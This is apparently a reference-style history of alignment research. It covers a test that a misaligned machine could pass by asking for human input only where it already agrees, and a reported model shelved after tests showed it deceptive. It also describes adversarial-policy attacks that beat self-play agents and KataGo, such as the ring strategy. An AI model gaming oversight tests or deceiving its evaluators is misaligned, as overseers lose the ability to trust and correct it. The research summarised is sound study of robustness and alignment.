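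Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggested that a machine's willingness to ask for human input might show how well aligned it is. A badly aligned machine loses more by being overruled, because people would change more of what it does. But they pointed out that a badly aligned machine could pass a simple version of this test by asking only about decisions on which it already agrees with people.

Their main argument comes from law. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it. Courts and customs add implied terms to the contract, and a worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

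"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that a robot needs to predict what the community would condemn in each situation and count that as a cost, rather than follow a fixed list of norms. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying medicine for trauma patients, nobody may care, unless the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. The paper conjectures that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on community norms in this way.

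The comparison between workers and robots is weakest on motivation. A worker already cares about money, reputation and other people's opinions, but a designer has to build an aversion to condemnation into the robot's reward function, and could misspecify that too. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea of incomplete contracts to language models and notes that the implications remain underexplored.

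### What pointless rules are good for

A robot that learns a community's norms will find many with no obvious use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, however much it means to the community. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The villagers mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, which suggests that these practices are rules and not just habits.

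In the paper's model, members of a group meet in pairs, and an outsider can obey or break a rule. One of the pair is the victim of any violation, and the other is a bystander who either always punishes violations or never does. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses in either case. Punishers lose a small amount in each interaction by signalling that they punish violations. Members can leave at any time for a payoff of 0, so if the loss from signalling is small enough, staying is worthwhile only when more than half the group are punishers.

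Nobody knows the true proportion of punishers, but each interaction provides some evidence. Silly rules add interactions without displacing important ones. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, members observe ten interactions for every important one and can learn about the group while little is at stake. The paper proves that when signalling doesn't reduce members' payoffs, the loss from uncertainty about the proportion of punishers becomes almost zero as the share of silly interactions approaches 100%.

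They then simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting. The agents always started by estimating that 60% of their group were punishers, but their confidence in that estimate varied. After meeting one non-punisher, a confident agent would lower its estimate only to 59%, while an unsure one would lower it to 40%.

| True share of punishers | Agents' confidence | Effect of more silly rules |
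|---|---|---|
| 60% | high | groups shrink and collapse more often as signalling costs mount |
| 60% | low | if signalling is cheap, groups survive better |
| 40% | low | if signalling is cheap, groups collapse sooner, which benefits their members |

In the second case, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly interactions still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before they stabilised. In the first case, the agents already knew what they needed to know, so silly rules only added signalling costs. With 90% silly interactions and a signalling cost of 0.02, a punisher loses 0.2 per important interaction, which equals the victim's average gain from one.

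The simulation shows how silly rules could help a group, but not that they exist for this reason. It also assumes that punishers enforce every rule. If people strictly enforced a dress code but ignored theft, seeing them enforce the dress code would give a false impression of safety.

"Legible Normativity for AI Alignment: The Value of Silly Rules" argues that an AI system that treats every enforced rule as equally important will make poor choices when it can't follow them all. The paper also considers whether people would find it harder to tell if the important rules still hold when large numbers of machines, such as self-driving cars, ignore the silly ones.

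*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applied the idea to reinforcement learning agents, which had to learn enforcement and compliance for themselves. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses silly rules to test whether language models can infer norms from how a simulated community behaves. It includes 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words. Because these norms are unlikely to appear in a model's training data, a model that follows them has probably learned them from the community.

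## 2019: experiments with deep reinforcement learning

The researchers who studied silly rules in 2018 programmed their simulated agents by hand. Other members of the centre were training neural networks, and the main results of two 2019 papers came from watching how trained networks played games. In one paper the networks were paired with people, and in the other they faced opponents trained to beat them. Both papers study self-play, in which a system learns a game by playing with or against copies of itself.

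Apart from the learned models of biased people, three smaller projects used neural networks to learn from human behaviour or judgements:

- Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, extended IRL to games that the machine sees as images. Their method played a simple catching game well. It scored some points in the racing game Enduro but did not match the expert it learned from.
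- Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, trained networks to imitate a demonstrator by giving them a reward of 1 for doing what the demonstrator did in the same situation and 0 for anything else. This did better than plain copying and about as well as a more complicated method that was then standard.
- Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a machine make up examples of behaviour, including unsafe behaviour, for a user to rate before it acted in the world. With simulated users, the rewards it learned carried over to new environments better than those from earlier methods.

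### When a human mistake helps and when it hurts

By 2019, self-play had helped programs beat human experts at Go and at the video games StarCraft and Dota, even though the programs had not played against people during training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suggested that the programs still played well against people because the games were competitive.

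The paper gives two small examples in which the machine moves first and the human replies. In the competitive one, the machine picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, both players receive the same score. The machine picks the move that leads to 8 points if the human replies well, but if the human makes a mistake, they both get 1, the worst score in the game.

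The same reasoning applies more generally. Write U(m, h) for the machine's payoff when it follows policy m and the human follows policy h, and suppose self-play has found the pair (m\*, h\*). In a competitive game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the pair is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. For every human policy h, this gives

U(m\*, h) ≥ U(m\*, h\*)

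In a cooperative game, if (m\*, h\*) is the best possible pair, the inequality is reversed:

U(m\*, h) ≤ U(m\*, h\*)

So if a person plays differently from h\*, the machine cannot do worse in the competitive game or better in the cooperative one.

The argument is textbook game theory. Carroll and colleagues present it in words and pictures, without proving a theorem. They use it to predict that neural network agents trained with copies of themselves will do much worse when they have to cooperate with people. The reassuring half of the argument also assumes that self-play finds an equilibrium, which practical training does not guarantee.

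Another problem with cooperative self-play is that it can produce private conventions. Programs trained together on the card game Hanabi learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable. No person would immediately understand this, but the network never has to cope with a partner who doesn't know the convention, because it trains only with copies of itself.

### Two cooks in a kitchen

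Carroll and colleagues tested their prediction in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a game in the tests lasted 400 steps. There were five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook quicker access to different things, so they should divide the work accordingly.
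- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, and the cooks have to avoid blocking each other as they go round it.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards a less obvious plan, which is to pass onions across the counter and not carry them round it.

The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a separate network on each half to imitate the players. One network became a training partner, and the other stood in for a real person in the tests, so no agent trained for human partners had practised with the network it was tested with.

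The researchers compared four main types of agent. One trained by self-play, another within a population of three agents, and a third with the imitator as its partner. The fourth was the imitator itself. In four of the five kitchens, the third agent began with self-play and gradually switched to training with the imitator, because otherwise it tended to let the imitator do all the cooking.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves or each other, but with the simulated person they struggled to match even the plain imitator. The agent trained with a human model did much better, coming closer to the score of a reference agent that had trained with the simulated person itself.

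The team also tried planning algorithms in two of the kitchens. A planner designed for a partner who played optimally did badly with the simulated person, largely because its plans assumed faster movement. A planner with an exact model of its partner did well. But when the planner used the training imitator as its model, the two players repeated the same moves until the game ended. An approximate model of the person, which had helped the learning agent, could make the planner fail, partly because the planning experiments allowed no randomness that might have broken these loops.

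Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, with each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better one in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was significant over the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and by population training (p < 0.01). In some cases, people scored higher with it than pairs of people did.

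These figures exclude 41 games, in many of which participants mainly watched the machine or got in its way. The researchers suspected that participants were trying to find its limits. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over population training remained. The effect was weaker with people than in simulation.

One likely reason is that people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the serving hatch by the same route, even with someone standing in the way, and players learned to move. In Coordination Ring, it usually kept to one direction and collided with oncoming players until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used only the top pot, so it waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often adjusted its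 route to the person's.

### Human data or more variety?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation. The imitators played more erratically than self-play agents, so training with one exposed an agent to more situations. Perhaps this variety helped, and it didn't matter that the data came from people. The researchers thought this unlikely because population training should also have added variety, and it hadn't helped. But their population had only three agents, which trained together and could have picked up similar habits.

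At DeepMind, Strouse, McKee and colleagues tried a much larger and more varied population in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: untrained, about half as good as the finished agent, and finished. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96. The separately trained partners had different habits, and the early versions prepared the new agent for people who play badly.

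In a study with 114 people, this agent scored significantly higher than the self-play, population and human-model agents, and participants preferred it. However, the human-model agent learned from only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third of the 2019 number, so more human data might have narrowed the gap between the two. Training with weak partners helped a great deal. With a simulated person, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for a version trained only with agents that had finished training. With a partner that behaved randomly, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

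*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of variety more directly. The researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, in which each agent practices only with copies of itself, and measured how well each worked with the other nine. They then trained ten more the same way, but started the practice games from situations that had come up when different agents were paired. This added unfamiliar situations without giving the agents a chance to learn each other's conventions.

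| Kitchen | Self-play, with a copy | Self-play, with another agent | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures came from unfamiliar situations, and that the game was therefore a poor test of coordination. Their explanation fits Forced Coordination very well. In Coordination Ring, unfamiliarity was only part of the problem, because scores with other agents doubled but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained.

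Their experiment also paired machines only with other machines. Separately trained agents worked together almost perfectly in Cramped Room. In the 2019 study, however, people in that kitchen had done better with the agent trained on human data. Gessler and colleagues found that even in Cramped Room, the 2019 agents could stop making progress when a person did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. The 2019 finding that self-play produces poor partners for people has therefore held up better than the proposed remedy. Human data helped, but later researchers got good results with people by varying the practice partners instead.

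Carroll and colleagues had also wanted to train one agent on many different kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen failed, and the combined method outperformed a method without the varied partners. For the same study, 73 people played in two of the original kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains agents with partners that play badly in different ways. This reduced collisions with people, but agents still generally scored lower with people than with other machines.

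In the new version of the game by Gessler and colleagues, cooks can see only part of the kitchen, and some information is hidden. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one of its kitchens, where only one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients the first one carries. This is very close to the cooking games the centre's members had used for CIRL, except that both cooks are now neural networks. *VS-Bench* (2025) uses the older version to test models that take in both images and text.

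### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis, Russell and three colleagues showed that an opponent could fool a trained agent simply by how it moved, even when the agent had learned through competitive self-play, which was supposed to be safe. Earlier researchers had found adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a neural network go wrong, such as a photograph with tiny changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. But an attacker usually can't edit what another machine sees. A pedestrian, for example, can't change the pixels in a self-driving car's camera image but can choose how to move in front of it.

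They call the agent under attack the victim. The attacker can play against it as often as it likes but cannot see inside its network, and the victim does not learn during the attack. Its policy can therefore be treated as part of the environment. If π_v is the victim's policy, the next state depends on the attacker's action a and on an action drawn from π_v:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), where a_v ~ π_v(s)

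Fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into an ordinary MDP, which standard reinforcement learning can solve. Carroll and colleagues did the same when they trained a cooking agent with a fixed model of a person. They rewarded their agent for helping the fixed player, while Gleave and colleagues rewarded theirs for winning.

The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that. They used four contests:

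- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other is the goalkeeper.
- In Sumo Humans, each of two human-shaped robots tries to stay standing until the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same aim, but the robots have four legs.

In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker won 47% of the time. The best of the five adversaries the team trained won 86%, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The goalkeeping adversary also beat its victims reliably without standing up.

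The attack was less successful in sumo, where falling over means losing. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best normal opponents did. The attack did badly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggested that victims are easier to attack when they observe more numbers that the opponent controls. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers for a human-shaped robot and 15 for an ant. But the two bodies also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

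### A victim that does better blindfolded

To test whether the victims did badly only because they had never seen an opponent on the ground, the researchers tried opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won up to half their games in Kick and Defend but less than 1% in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, where unfamiliarity alone therefore could not explain the result.

A more revealing test hid the adversary from the victim. The researchers replaced the victim's information about its opponent's position with fixed numbers for a typical starting position, and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the opponent's win rate in You Shall Not Pass:

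| Opponent | Runner can see it | Runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did much worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way. The activity inside the victim's network also differed more from normal against the adversary than against an opponent moving at random.

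Free information never harms the ideal robot in the off-switch game, but the runner shows how far a trained network can be from that ideal. A robot controlled by such a network could also lose by waiting for a person's reply, if the reply confused it.

Gleave and colleagues tested the obvious defence, which is to retrain the victim against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass to about 10%, but the victim lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. Retraining against both opponents reduced this loss, although the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, about ten percentage points more than before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained victims, and these won at least as often as the first had.

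The new adversaries won in a different way, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The researchers found this encouraging because the retrained runner was no longer so easily confused, and they suggested that more rounds of retraining against a wider range of opponents might work. Critics could still doubt how much the result mattered, since simulated robots that can barely run are far less capable than the strongest systems trained by self-play.

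### The same weakness in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), again including Russell, removed that doubt in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

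The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and trained another adversary. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

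The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but the adversary is bad at Go and amateurs can beat it. Experts can also learn the ring strategy and use it without a computer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs that lose to it, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

The result shows where the argument about competitive games goes wrong. Idealised versions of self-play do converge to an equilibrium, and a program at equilibrium could not be exploited like this. KataGo played far better than any person but had not reached equilibrium. Its copies never used the ring strategy effectively against it, so it never learned to defend against it. A cooperative agent fails in a similar way when a human cook does something its copies never did.

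Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

1. KataGo's developer had been adding examples of the ring attack to its training since December 2022. The improved program defended well against the original adversary, but new ones beat it. One won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at a moderate level of search, with a different trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A new ring attack won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
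2. The researchers then alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds, much as the 2019 paper had proposed. Each retrained program learned to beat the previous adversary. But a fresh adversary won 81% of games against the final program at moderate search, using less than 5% as much computation as the defence had.
3. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, a type that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Ring attacks worked on this program too.

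The repairs helped a little. The attacks became less reliable when the defended programs searched further, and they took more compute to train. But most of the successful ones were still variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to defend against after a short explanation. The programs had learned to answer particular examples without learning the general idea. Changing the network made no difference, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that the problem was self-play itself, because a program that meets only its own style of play is unlikely to explore others.

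The newest KataGo version in those tests dates from May 2024. In an August 2026 livestream, Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said that people can beat the strongest Go programs by playing chaotic, apparently foolish moves (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This sounds like the same weakness, but a livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

A month earlier, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo two games to one, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The match provides little evidence about adversarial attacks. Shin received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the account of the second game in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won that game by playing an opening that left less of the board to fight over and then protecting the lead.

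## 2018–2019: essays, a newsletter and a book against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, deals with the danger of a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective. KataGo has the opposite problem, since its programmers gave it the right objective, winning at Go, but the ring attack works because the program sometimes pursues that objective badly. The book is conceptual work, as are the essays on value learning that Rohin Shah wrote in 2018 and 2019 as a doctoral student at the centre. Russell and Shah both distrusted fixed objectives, but they disagreed about how much we can learn about a machine from a utility function.

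### The standard model and three principles

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people supply an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Course slides from UC Davis reproduce his main distinction, that a machine is intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its own objectives and beneficial if they are likely to achieve ours.

Russell thinks the standard model worked in the laboratory because machines there could do so little. In an interview reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he gave the example of a robot that can only drive around a lab. Someone who tells it to go to the lift can foresee most of what might happen. A machine with many more options can meet its objective in ways nobody considered. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything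 he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food and family. In one of the book's examples, a robot reduces the acidity of the oceans by asphyxiating humanity.

The harm a reward can cause depends on what the robot is able to do. In the flat with the white rug, a reward for delivering the cup quickly is almost harmless if the robot can only roll between rooms, since the worst it can do is dirty the rug. A robot with the same reward and control of the locks might shut the owner out of the kitchen to keep its path clear.

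Russell proposed three principles to replace the standard model:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

He wrote these to guide developers, not as commands to program into a machine. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" includes any choice between options. The machine must also give some probability, perhaps a tiny one, to every logically possible preference. In principle this keeps it from ruling out the true preferences at the start, but no computer could store a list of every possibility. The later Minecraft study had 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and even those were limited to houses.

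Some steps in the book's argument rest on the centre's technical papers, while others are informal:

| Step | Support by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|
| People can't write down everything they care about | Examples, and the comparison with incomplete contracts |
| A machine with a fixed objective will resist being switched off | The informal argument about fetching the coffee |
| A machine that is uncertain about its objective will accept being switched off | A theorem that assumes a rational human and a correct prior |
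| Behaviour reveals preferences | Algorithms that work in small tests, given assumptions about how people choose |
| One machine can serve people who disagree | A theorem that leaves each person's initial influence open |
| Such machines can replace ordinary AI | Small kitchens, grid worlds and user studies |

The third principle is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want.

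Russell describes the new model as "strictly more general" than the standard one. He is right, because a machine that is certain of its objective is a special case in which the prior assigns all probability to one reward function. But the added generality makes planning harder, as the cooking games had shown.

### Must a capable machine have goals?

Russell's argument starts with machines that have objectives. Shah asked whether intelligence alone gives us any reason to expect them.

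Many people in AI safety thought it did, because of what they called coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. A trader can give her a cherry for her apple, a banana for the cherry and an apple for the banana. She ends up with an apple again and has lost three pennies.

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s extends this idea to gambles. If an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, one of which rules out such circles, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The argument about AI then went as follows:

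1. If people could see how to exploit a superintelligent machine, the machine could see it too and would fix the problem if that was worthwhile.
2. The machine will therefore look to us as if it maximises expected utility.
3. A machine that maximises expected utility is dangerous if its utility function is even slightly wrong.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted the first two steps but showed that the second has almost no content. Take any policy at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

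U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the policy maximises U. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises the expected value of a utility function that rewards each twitch. The woman with the fruit also maximises expected utility if her utility function rewards going round in circles. So knowing that a machine maximises some utility function does not rule out any behaviour.

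A commenter pointed out that the construction needs a fix if the task can end early. If the policy switches the robot off at its second step, a robot that follows it gets a total reward of 2. A robot that skips the shutdown and then follows the policy's instructions for eight more steps gets 9. Giving no reward after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

The theorem constrains behavior more when utilities apply to snapshots of the world rather than to whole histories. An apple then has the same value before and after the three swaps, so the woman has lost money. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's utilities would apply only to snapshots.

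Shah later described the theorem as a compact way of recording choices. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and ten utilities are enough to record the choice within each pair and between any two gambles on those outcomes. But the theorem doesn't restrict what the ten numbers are, and AI risk depends on how a machine ranks outcomes.

The essay also questions the third step. If a utility function wrongly gives the maximum score to a history in which someone stubs a toe, both the error and the harm are small. Serious harm is more likely when a machine pursues a broad goal that is slightly wrong, but that scenario already assumes the machine has a goal.

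Shah agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent robot that only twitched. He also expected a machine with an explicitly programmed utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because people can write down only fairly simple functions. But he argued that such predictions depend on what people build and do not follow from intelligence alone.

### Replies to Shah

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Shah had missed how the argument works. He said that when developers train a system by grading later outcomes, strategies that run in circles score badly, so training removes strange preferences about histories even though the theorem allows them.

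This is the strongest reply, because developers do train systems this way, but it adds a premise. Another commenter observed that the danger follows from the machine's competence only once part of the argument has shown that the machine cares about outcomes. Shah had left room for such a premise. He had thought deep reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce general AI, and when he later came to think it more likely, he also thought it more likely that powerful systems would pursue goals.

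Grace (2021) defended a weaker connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, in which coherence arguments can count against behaviour without ruling it out. A possible example is a system that pursues a goal only some of the time. The part with the goal has a reason to remove habits that interfere with that goal, so the whole system may become more goal-directed. When a commenter made a similar suggestion, Shah found it plausible but thought that proving it would require assumptions about the rest of the system.

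Other replies appealed to simplicity. After 300 steps, a robot that sees one of two things at each step could have any of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ histories. No physical machine could store an arbitrary action for each history, so real systems must follow a more compact rule, and pursuing a goal is one such rule. Shah answered that a random number generator wired to a robot's motors is also compact but has no goal. The simplicity argument makes it more likely that a system that does something difficult and useful has a goal, but does not prove it.

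Another objection was that Shah had attacked a claim nobody made, and that Yudkowsky had argued only that *if* an agent pursues goals, it should maximise expected utility. Shah replied that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not anyone had intended it. Daniel Filan, a colleague at the centre, thought the essay useful because it narrows down which arguments for worrying about goal-directed machines are valid.

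The argument continued for years. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments*, an index of posts on the subject, includes Alex Turner's work on when most coherent preferences give an agent the same incentives, such as to stay switched on. It also lists *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by Elliott Thornley and a co-author.

### Two ways to give up fixed objectives

Russell keeps the idea of a utility function but makes the machine uncertain which utility function is right. Shah's essay suggests trying to build systems that neither pursue goals nor explicitly maximise a reward. In the comments, he cited Google Maps, which finds good routes without trying to acquire resources or protect itself. A critic objected that Google Maps works within a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model and discover that resources are useful.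 Shah did not think that the ability to plan was enough to make a system seek resources.

Shah's objection does little to weaken the case for assistance games as a design. Their designers write the utility function into the game, so the machine has an explicit objective even though it is uncertain about the details. The objection matters more when someone uses the standard model to predict the behaviour of a machine that nobody designed that way, such as a neural network trained on text. We can't predict anything from the claim that it maximises some utility function until we know something about how it was trained or works inside.

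### The Alignment Newsletter

Shah started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, in April 2018. By September 2020 it had more than 1,700 email subscribers, according to Russell, and a team of 12 had summarised almost 1,500 papers. The newsletter appeared in English and Mandarin, and the team put all its summaries in a public spreadsheet.

The summaries usually came with an opinion about the work. Shah's essay on coherence appeared in early December 2018, and issue 35 of the newsletter linked to it within days. A year later, an issue led with double descent, in which a neural network's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the network grows. A 2020 issue led with the case for measuring AI progress rigorously.

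Much of the theoretical debate took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, while many of the centre's experimental papers appeared at machine learning conferences. Someone who followed only the forums or only the conferences could learn about the other from the weekly newsletter, which the team emailed to subscribers and also posted on both forums. The subscriber count indicates how many people the summaries reached, but not how often a theorist changed an argument because of an experiment, or the reverse.

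### How people received the book

Most newspaper reviews of the book were favourable. Ian Sample, in *The Guardian*, called it the most important book on AI that year. James McConnachie, in *The Times*, found it fascinating but thought its technical parts too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty, wrote in an endorsement that the book had "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns. This shows that a leading researcher changed his mind, though endorsements are poor evidence about whether an argument is right.

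The main critics were David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, who wrote in *Nature*, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in *The New York Times*. Both doubted that machines would become superintelligent in the way Russell feared. They also thought a truly intelligent machine would have enough common sense not to suffocate everyone while repairing the oceans.

Their point about common sense confuses knowing what people want with caring about it. The machine in Russell's example might know that people would object, but if its objective doesn't include their survival, that knowledge only helps it anticipate their resistance. OpenAI's experience in 2026 also counts against the idea that good values come with ability. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after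 tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

The 2020 edition of Russell's textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use, also covers the risks of the standard model and most of the centre's technical work on its replacement. AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025) announced a $25,000 prize for his work on the "conceptual and theoretical foundations" of provably beneficial AI.

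### Whether language models fit the argument

In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said that the book's criticism of the standard model does not apply directly to language models, because they do not optimise a fixed objective. He thought their design was worse, because developers train them to imitate people, who act on goals, so the simplest successful imitator may have goals too. It would then pursue those goals for itself, like a robot that watches someone fetch a coffee and tries to drink one. His example was chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them.

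This is another informal argument from simplicity, and Shah's essay gives a reason to be cautious about it. A chatbot that proposes marriage behaves as if it wants to marry, but many mechanisms could produce the same words.

Russell continued to recommend assistance games. In the abstract of a February 2025 talk (University of Oxford, *Institute for Ethics in AI Colloquium*, 2025), he called them promising but listed open questions for philosophers and regulators. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that language models were reaching their limits and that newer reasoning models combine them with classical algorithms that search through possible reasoning steps. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning that rewards successful results, which brings back the explicit objectives the book warned about.

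When The Information asked Stuart Russell about OpenAI's shelved model in October 2026, he said, "I think it's about time." InternetUA reports that he also regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. People take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what we want and then leaving it to work alone, but he considers such a machine unattainable. His second principle already had the machine start out uncertain about what people want.

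Russell called for governments to certify models before release, as they do passenger aircraft. The centre's theorems could not yet serve as evidence for certification, because they apply to machines that solve assistance games, and he had said in 2024 that such machines were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

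## What the publication list shows when sorted by method

The "Specific outputs" section of Russell's 2020 progress report lists the centre's main works and explains why each matters. Sixteen of the technical papers listed had appeared in some form by the end of 2019. The centre groups them by topic, so the classification by method below is this reference's own.

Earlier sections describe fifteen of the sixteen. The other is *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), by Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell. It develops the theorem about a robot whose owners disagree about the facts and tries out a simple robot of this kind in a small simulation.

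### Four questions about each paper

The classification asks four yes-or-no questions:

- **Theorem:** Does the paper prove a general mathematical result? Deriving a formula or an algorithm is not enough.
- **Small simulation:** Does it test its ideas in a toy world, where any simulated people follow rules that the researchers wrote?
- **Human participants:** Does it use data on how real people behaved in an experiment?
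- **Neural network:** Does it test what a trained network does? A network or classifier that only helps with a calculation does not count.

| Item | Subject | First appeared | Theorem | Small simulation | Human participants | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | The CIRL game | 2016 | yes | yes | – | – |
| 3b | Faster planning for CIRL | 2018 | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 3c | The assistive bandit | 2019 | yes | yes | – | yes |
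| 4a | The off-switch game | 2016 | yes | yes | – | – |
| 4b | Obedient robots | 2017 | yes | yes | – | – |
| 5a | Inverse reward design | 2017 | – | yes | – | – |
| 5b | Active inverse reward design | 2018 | – | yes | – | – |
| 6a | Pragmatic robots | 2017 | – | yes | – | – |
| 6b | Cooking with people in *Overcooked* | 2019 | – | – | yes | yes |
| 6c | Learning people's biases | 2019 | – | yes | – | yes |
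| 6d | Mistaken beliefs about a device | 2018 | – | yes | yes | – |
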